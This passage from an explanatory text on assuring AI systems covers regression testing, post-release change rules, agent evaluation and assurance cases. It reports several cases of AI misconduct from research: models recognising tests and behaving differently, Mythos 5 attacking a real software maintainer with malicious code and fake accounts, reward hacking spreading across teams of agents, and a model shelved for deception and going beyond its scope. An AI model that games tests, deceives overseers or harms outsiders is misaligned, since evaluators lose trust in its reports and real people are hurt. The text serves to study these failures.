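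Running both versions on the same encounters also makes the comparison more sensitive. The update corrected 50 misses and introduced 30 new ones. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about 3% of the time. If the makers had instead tested each version on a different set of 10,000 encounters, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one between 100 and 80 misses about 13% of the time.

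Shadow running can compare an old and a new version on current traffic. The old version drives while the new one receives the same images, and people check the encounters in which the two disagree. They can find regressions this way without labelling every encounter, but they miss the errors that both versions make.

A release gate could limit the number of regressions as well as the average miss rate. A limit of zero would block almost every retrained network, because some borderline cases nearly always change. It makes more sense to set strict limits for dangerous groups of cases and a looser one for the rest. The test set has to change too. Alenezi writes the aim as a condition that must hold at every time t:

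c_t ∈ A(S_t)

Here c_t is the current configuration, S_t is the current specification, and A(S_t) is the set of configurations that satisfy S_t. If children on scooters become common and the makers never add them to the tests, an update can satisfy the outdated specification without meeting current users' needs.

### Carrying evidence across a change

Discarding the previous version's operating record after every update wastes a lot of evidence. But that record counts in full only if the new version is certain to be at least as safe, which is hard to show for a learned component.

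Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle course using conservative Bayesian inference. They consider an unchanged vehicle that has operated in winter and now faces summer. The assessor states a confidence φ that its failure probability in summer is no higher than in winter:

Pr(X_summer ≤ X_winter) = φ

In their example φ is 90%, because difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and only 9% of summer driving. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and wants to show that its summer failure rate is at most one in 1,000. They calculate that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter can replace about 120 in summer. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

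The exact figures need checking. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a worst-case confidence of 84.4% with no winter evidence and 200 clean summer scenarios. But the confidence is only 82.7% for an assessor who gives the summer failure probability an 80% chance of being one in 10,000 and a 20% chance of being just above one in 1,000, which satisfies all the stated conditions. The exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 is therefore best treated as a rough illustration, though the conclusion that old evidence deserves only partial credit is sensible.

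They leave software updates to future work, and φ would be harder to justify there. Weather records can show that summer has less rain, but no comparable record can show that a retrained network is at least as good as the old one in every important situation. A paired test with few regressions would help, but it would provide little evidence about failures that occur once in a million encounters.

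### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Millions of people noticed a different kind of regression in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, when an update to its language model GPT-4o made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and described how it had tested the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

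The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memories of each user. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Reward signals score the answers a model writes during training, and the training program then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

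For example, suppose the main signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and each of three changes favours the flattering answer by 1.2 points. The frank answer still wins by 1.8 points with any one change, but the flattering answer wins by 0.6 points with all three, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model offline on stored data sets, and the results generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it and hadn't asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable figures and released the update.

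The A/B test was poor protection against this fault. OpenAI's comparisons use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, and OpenAI had also used ratings of this kind in training the model. If users tend to approve of flattery, a flattering model scores well both in training and in the comparison. A larger test would only have measured the same approval more precisely. The expert testers' impressions were less precise but valuable because they came from a different source.

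The rollout was also too fast to limit exposure much. It started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the behaviour was unacceptable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so limiting the release to 1% of them over the weekend would have exposed at most about five million people. OpenAI might not have recognised the problem from that group, since its earlier small test had looked favourable.

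Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that corrections of this kind are too urgent for full retraining. An emergency prompt creates a configuration that nobody has had long to test, so it helps to have an earlier version ready to restore.

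OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early phase for users willing to give direct feedback. These measures address the known fault, but the tests may not measure the next one either.

### Rules for changes after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer may need a new review for a significant change. For devices with AI, it lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

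- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, which covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures
- an assessment of their benefits and risks and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach that satisfies the law. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version, keeps the same three parts. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the 2024 text differed little from the 2023 draft, except that its title covered AI in general instead of only machine learning.

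Under such a plan, the maker of a program that assesses skin lesions might retrain it on pictures from a new camera and release the update only if it still detects at least 95% of melanomas. The plan wouldn't cover extending the program from adults to children. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

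The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on what happens after release. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether it still complies with the Act. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. But as with the FDA's plans, the Act allows for changes agreed in advance. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

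An advance plan works best for changes whose effects the manufacturer can foresee and measure. It would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery unless someone had thought to include a test for it. Monitoring can reveal such surprises, but only after people have been exposed to them.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, giving European providers more time to prepare. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Road vehicles that need EU type approval have separate rules, and most of the Act's duties don't apply to them directly.

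## Testing agents built on language models

Testers can judge a chatbot one answer at a time, but an agent also takes actions. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending a message, and the program carries it out with a tool. The program then adds the result to the text the model uses to choose its next action. One run can take hundreds of steps.

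Suppose the company behind the delivery vehicle uses an agent to handle complaints about missing parcels. The agent reads the complaint, looks up the vehicle's log, and issues a refund or books a second delivery. In Alenezi's notation, the prompt p, which was empty for the pedestrian detector, now contains most of the instructions. The agent's behaviour also depends on text outside the configuration, such as the complaint, the log and messages from other agents. The agent receives some of this text only because of its earlier actions, so one wrong step can change everything that follows.

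Small error rates add up over a long run. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 steps. Tests of single steps can't show whether the agent would then correct the mistake or build on it.

### Components, trajectories and systems

A component test examines one part or step in isolation, such as whether the model writes a correct query for the vehicle's log. A trajectory test examines a whole run, from the task through every action to the final result. It might reveal that the agent issues the refund even when the query fails. A system test adds everything the agent works with in service, including real permissions, monitors, people and other agents. It might reveal that two agents handling the same complaint both pay the customer.

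*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes why conventional tests only partly cover agents built on language models. An agent can take different sequences of steps on the same task, so testers have to define the acceptable variation instead of one expected sequence. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are also too vague and context-dependent to specify completely.

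An oracle that checks only the final result can pass an agent that got there by a forbidden route. This is a common problem. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities. Testers therefore need to check the agent's actions as well as the result.

### When an agent recognises the test

All the statistical bounds on failure assume that behaviour in tests is a sample of behaviour in use. An agent that can recognise a test may break this assumption. Let r be the share of test runs that the agent recognises, m_t the share of those in which it breaks a rule, and m the share in which it breaks one when it takes the situation for real. The testers then observe

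(1 − r) × m + r × m_t

If the agent breaks a rule in 1% of real runs, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, testers will see it break the rule in only 0.1% of test runs. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 clean test runs would normally support an upper bound of one in 1,000. Here, only the 300 runs that the agent doesn't recognise as tests count, so the bound is one in 100. Testers who don't know what share of tests the agent recognises can't set a bound.

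This matters only if the agent can tell tests from real use and behaves differently when it recognises a test, and if testers cannot identify those runs and set them aside. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. Its behaviour only has to depend on cues that occur mostly in tests. Vadlamani and colleagues mention an older example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers had deliberately programmed cars to run cleaner in official tests than on the road.

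There is good evidence that agents can find such cues. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent confined to a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures.

An agent can also mistake real people for part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the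 project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported in October that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had wrongly described the people it was targeting as simulated. The idea had some basis, since such exercises do contain simulated parts, but the model often supported it with bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, which human programmers also use.

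### Eight models in a hundred scenarios

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) built 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the incident was isolated. Each exercise had a permitted target and outsiders the agent was not supposed to touch. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

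| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

An alignment test checks whether a model respects the limits it has been given. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also much more often raised the possibility that they were in such a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

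Discarding the runs in which a model voices suspicion may leave in others where it recognised the test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers named alignment as at least part of the purpose. The question may have prompted some of these answers, so the true rate of recognition could be between the two figures or outside them.

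A score of zero can also have different causes. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. The later Anthropic models and GPT-6 Astra mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might overcome the obstacles, so testers should check why a model did not attack before counting the run as evidence of restraint.

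Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones, but they are still somewhat ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real outsiders. However, the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the outsiders existed, and the July incident shows that a model can mistake real targets for simulated ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right for deciding whether a problem exists, but not for estimating how often it will occur.

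### Tests built from usage records

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by starting from real records instead of invented scenarios. They take a logged run, stop it just before an important decision, and let the model under test continue. For the complaints agent, they might collect 1,000 cases in which it was about to issue a refund. The customers' messages and the logs are real, so they contain no clues left by a scenario writer. Cases drawn at random also follow the operational profile.

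Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the record of the July incident. When an agent's work becomes too long to keep in full, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Another program, which had no internet access, simulated the tools' responses to prevent further harm.

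Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section containing an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer, using the same summaries. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, this is strong evidence against using component tests in place of trajectory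 tests. Mythos 5 would have done much better on a questionnaire about right and wrong than its conduct deserved.

The replay exposed the behaviour reliably, but using a real record did not prevent models from recognising the simulation. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it did so too often. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, and they suspect this was partly because it more often considered that it might be in an alignment test. As in a replayed drive, everything after the first new decision is simulated, so the fidelity of the simulation matters here too.

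One remedy is to judge only the next action, before the simulator has to respond. Records work well for testing a chatbot this way, because its next answer is often all that matters, but for an agent the test misses whatever would have happened 50 steps later. A replay also gives the new model a history of an older model's decisions, which the new model might never have made. Records can't cover new tools or new uses, so developers need other evidence for those, such as a limited release.

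### How cheating spreads between agents

Developers often run many agents together, and results for one agent don't necessarily carry over to a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent either accepted the failure or reported the faulty test.

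Vaid found that agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If some problems invite cheating, they would produce both the first cheat and the later ones, so this comparison could exaggerate the effect. Vaid therefore also ran tests with planted records. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most experiments, one planted cheat labeled "accepted" raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. In GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 86%. The 44% rate with no cheat in the record probably comes from a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. In another experiment, single agents given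 that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

A low cheating rate for one agent can therefore become a high rate for a team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, the chance that at least one does is 69%. If the check accepts that cheat and every agent sees it, Vaid's figures of 94% and 4% imply that about two-thirds of submissions in the next round will be cheats on average.

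Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly before the check had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

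Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings, and 30% when they did not.

Among agents that went on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

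The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The results show that a test of a single agent can miss a large effect. The percentages don't measure how often cheating starts or spreads in commercial use, because all the tasks were programming problems with one wrong test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

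### When nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can also do worse than a single agent without any of them breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, at $4,000 each. Adding $500 for each of the other 73 brings the average to at least $1,445.

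The researchers measured how each group resolved the conflict. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on another, and more capable models don't reliably have smaller gaps.

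Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. After the researchers accounted for these differences, the single agent's average advantage over the team fell from 24 percentage points to 4. The explanation was much weaker for the news task. A language model classified the agents' behaviour. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgement.

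The best results came from making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone at the start. Together, these measures brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. Giving one programmer this responsibility helped with most models even without the specification, but the specification alone helped inconsistently. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

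Adding a reviewer gave little protection in either study. In Vaid's experiments, the reviewer caught the cheats but left them where others could copy them. In Srinivasan's teams, the reviewers didn't reliably make up for having no one in charge of the whole. All of Srinivasan's teams ran on Anthropic's models, so it is unclear whether a safety lead would help as much with other models.

### A release that testing stopped

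Despite these difficulties, testing can change a decision about whether to release a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to introduce in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond the original request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done.

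OpenAI had tests for this behaviour, which it had lacked for GPT-4o's flattery, and it could compare the results with those of an earlier model. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, but that is less of a problem for this decision than it would have been for an approval. If a model deceives people even when it may suspect a test, there is little reason to expect it to behave better in use.

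The case doesn't show how many faults such tests miss. A model with the same tendencies that behaved well whenever it detected a test might have passed. Cancelling a release doesn't remove every risk, since a company can still use the model internally. Jain said that OpenAI wanted internal development to be safe too.

### Which evidence exists for agents

Research on testing agents is growing fast but unevenly. Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records and selected 262 papers, four-fifths of them from 2025 and 2026. They classed 105 as mainly about behaviour, meaning how well agents carry out tasks, and only 14 as mainly about temporal validity, meaning whether a result still holds as the agent's memory, software and surroundings change. The shortage is probably real, because one of their largest searches was specifically for work on drift.

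The methods also differ by topic. Work on groups of agents consists mainly of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores, while work on regulation consists mainly of assurance cases and analyses of the rules. Little research connects the two. Regulators of medical devices, for example, already expect evidence that covers a product's whole life, but the methods for producing it are scattered across separate fields. A developer with a benchmark score for the complaints agent would find little guidance on which claim the score supports, or on how many updates the agent can go through before the score is no longer valid.

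These counts don't measure the quality of the papers, and a single reviewer did the screening. The review includes only work that first appeared by the end of March 2026, so it leaves out AISI's investigation and both studies of teams.

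## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

Developers combine tests, proofs and monitoring results in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. When the argument is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case.

### A short case for the delivery vehicle

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for assurance cases for Dstl, a British defence laboratory. In their notation, a case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the brakes work on wet roads". Evidence is a fact that is relevant to a claim, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, supports a larger claim.

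The makers of the delivery vehicle could claim that, within its operational design domain, it fails to stop short of a person in at most 10 of 100,000 encounters. Tests can support or refute this claim, whereas "the vehicle is safe" is too vague to test. The makers would then divide the 10 allowed failures among three smaller claims.

| Claim | Failures allowed per 100,000 encounters | Main evidence |
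|---|---|---|
| The detector finds the person before 19.1 metres | 7 | Tests on encounters drawn at random from the operational profile |
| Once the detector reports a person, the vehicle stops in time | 1 | Proof from the equations of motion; brake tests |
| The vehicle slows or stops when conditions such as ice or darkness break the assumptions | 2 | Tests of the monitor and fallback |

The argument is that every failure to stop falls under at least one row, so the allowances add up to an upper limit, as they do in the vehicle's contracts. This step needs its own justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. The step would be wrong if, for example, a remote assistant could tell the vehicle to drive on, because no row covers a wrong answer from the assistant.

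Splitting the claim doesn't make it easier for a bad vehicle to pass. If the vehicle fails more than 10 times in 100,000, at least one row exceeds its allowance, and a test at 95% confidence has at most a 5% chance of passing that row. Splitting does require more testing, since by the 3/p rule the detector needs about 43,000 encounters without a miss, compared with 30,000 for a test of the whole vehicle. But the makers can use cheaper evidence for each part, such as stored pictures for the detector and a test track for the brakes.

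### Reasons why a step may fail

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of an assurance case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. For example, if one encounter in 1,000 involves a child on a scooter and the detector misses a quarter of these children, those misses alone cause 25 failures in 100,000 encounters, but the detector is allowed only 7. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as wrong labels on the test pictures. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the test results may be correct for the original network, but the engineers have since compressed it to fit a cheaper chip.

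Engineers can respond to a defeater by adding evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduced a method in which they search for defeaters systematically. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case built this way is complete only when they have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. In practice, they can do this only for defeaters that someone has thought of.

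The table shows which gap each method closes and where to look for defeaters.

| Method | Gap it closes | Assumption it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests from the operational profile | How often the system fails | Use resembles the tests, and someone notices every failure |
| Metamorphic and search-based tests | Faults that random tests rarely reach | The testers chose the right relations and conditions |
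| Simulation | Encounters too rare or dangerous to stage | The real system fails about as often as the simulated one |
| Checks on data and code | Leakage, broken records and wrong labels | The reference labels and baselines are correct |
| Network verification | Every input in a stated range | The property is the right one, and the deployed network behaves like the verified one |
| System models and contracts | What each part must achieve | The equations and error probabilities match reality |
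| Runtime monitoring and fallback | Conditions that change during use | The monitor doesn't fail together with the component, and the fallback is safe |
| Staged release | Surprises in real use | Early use resembles later use, and the developers measure the relevant harm |

### Using one method's results in another

Suppose the delivery vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian in fog during a pilot. Engineers recreate the encounter in a simulator and vary the fog's density. They find that the detector meets its limit only if people are visible from at least 40 metres, so they tighten the contract's assumption from 30 metres to 40. They set the monitor to slow the vehicle whenever visibility falls below 50 metres, which leaves a margin for measurement error. The monitor now checks an assumption that the braking proof relies on.

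A monitor can also check assumptions that nobody has written down. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* describes detecting unfamiliar inputs as continuously comparing operating data with the assumptions implicit in the training data.

Errors can spread along the same path. If simulated fog blurs pictures less than real fog does, the engineers will set the threshold too low, and the vehicle will drive at full speed in conditions that the detector can't handle. The simulation result, the monitor threshold and the proof in the assurance case would then all depend on the same unrealistic fog. The original failure also stops being an independent test once the engineers have adjusted the system to it, so they need new encounters in fog to show that the repair works.

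### When safeguards fail together

Engineers who add a second safeguard may be tempted to multiply the failure rates. If a component fails once in 1,000 uses and a monitor misses 1% of those failures, both fail in

1/1,000 × 1% = 10⁻⁵

of uses, or one in 100,000. This is correct only if 1% is the monitor's miss rate on the component's own failures. A miss rate from some other collection of difficult pictures won't do.

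Suppose that the training pictures include many children on scooters with the wrong label, "no person". The component learns to ignore these children. The monitor, which looks for unfamiliar pictures, accepts them because the same training data contain many similar ones. If they cause half of the component's failures, the monitor misses about half, and the joint rate is

1/1,000 × 50% = 5 × 10⁻⁴

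or one in 2,000, which is 50 times higher.

By the 3/p rule, showing that the 1% is correct requires the monitor to catch 300 of the component's failures without missing one, and the component needs about 300,000 uses to produce that many. Testing the component and monitor together for a joint rate of 10⁻⁵ also takes 300,000 uses. Multiplying the rates therefore saves testing only if engineers can obtain failures in fewer uses, for example by staging them. They then have to show that the staged failures resemble those in use.

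### Experiments on independence

Software engineers studied this problem long before learned components became common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. In their 1980s experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

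The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But as many as eight failed on the same input, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. The students had worked separately, but when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, they gave similar answers.

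Supporters of N-version programming replied that a better development process could make failures independent. Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible experiment could confirm independence for the most demanding systems. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test still has a 92% chance of showing none. Wrongly assuming independence can also greatly understate the risk. In another of their examples, three versions each fail on one input in a million and receive one input a second. The probability of system failure is about 10⁻⁸ per hour if the failures are independent, but could be as high as about 1% if they are not.

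In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of the students. They varied the agent, the language model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which all the agents had received.

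Voting still reduced failures in this experiment by a factor of three. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. With independent failures, the average over all groups would have been below one, a reduction by a factor of several hundred. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures at all, so the remaining third must have averaged about 416, slightly more than the average for a single program.

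Programs can also look different but fail in the same way. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) criticises earlier research on code from language models for measuring correctness, quality and variety, none of which shows whether the programs fail independently.

These experiments tested programs written to a common specification, so their figures don't apply directly to a learned detector and its monitor. But shared training data, like a shared specification, can lead to shared errors, and different language models often give the same wrong answers. This is another reason to check the delivery vehicle's camera with a radar instead of a second network trained on the same pictures.

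### AMLAS, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is voluntary guidance that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It covers the learned component, whose argument then becomes part of the safety case for the whole system. Engineers go through six stages:

1. Define the scope of the component's safety case.
2. Derive the component's safety requirements.
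3. Collect and check the data.
4. Train the network.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Integrate it into the system and test the result.

Each stage ends with an argument, and the whole process involves 34 items, such as requirements, data sets and test results.

UL 4600 covers complete autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision, and requires a safety case for them. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020 and revised it in 2022 and 2023. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of an outcome-based approach, which sets objectives but lets developers choose how to show they have met them.

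ISO/PAS 8800 applies to AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example because a detector is not good enough. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. Such a specification lasts up to three years, and ISO can extend it once but must then convert or withdraw it.

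This guidance helps developers decide what to include in a case, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

### The SMIRK case

Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, their pedestrian emergency braking system, and published the complete assurance case in 2022 with the code and data. SMIRK exists only in a simulator. Its operational design domain is a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 kilometres per hour.

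When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera picture. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks the result. The cage uses a second network, an autoencoder, to recognise unfamiliar pictures. The autoencoder tries to reproduce the picture and does so poorly if the picture is unlike its training data. SMIRK brakes only if the cage accepts the detection. The cage can therefore prevent needless braking, but it can't make SMIRK brake for a pedestrian the first network has missed.

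Borg and colleagues trained the detector on three simulated adults in ordinary clothes. They verified it on three other figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The table shows results for the verification pictures.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
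| Sequences of five pictures with at least two misses, within 80 metres | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the cage, the detector exceeded the limit on false detections, partly because it mistook pyramids for people. With the cage, it met all three limits in the table but missed many more pedestrians.

Of these 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, 2,546 involved the construction worker. His miss rate per picture, over all distances, rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The cage probably rejected him because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. Borg and colleagues paid more attention to children, for whom the detector was less accurate overall, mainly beyond 80 metres.

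The case is also inconsistent. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of the five-picture sequences, but the test results use a limit of 3%. SMIRK with its cage had two or more misses in 2.3% of the sequences, so it meets the 3% limit but not the written requirement.

In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian in two of them. The requirement was to start emergency braking, so SMIRK satisfied it even in the two collisions. It also braked in 25 repeats with small random changes. Even if all 50 runs had been random draws from real use, they would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

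Borg and colleagues concluded that they had enough evidence for the learned component within its narrow domain, and they described the limits of that evidence. The detector often missed partly hidden pedestrians. The autoencoder was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and acknowledged that more realistic signatures might have changed the system tests. The case doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and they warned against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

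### Whether assurance cases improve safety

Supporters argue that a written case exposes assumptions that test reports would hide. The SMIRK case gives this view some support, since outsiders can see that its limit is inconsistent only because Borg and colleagues published both figures.

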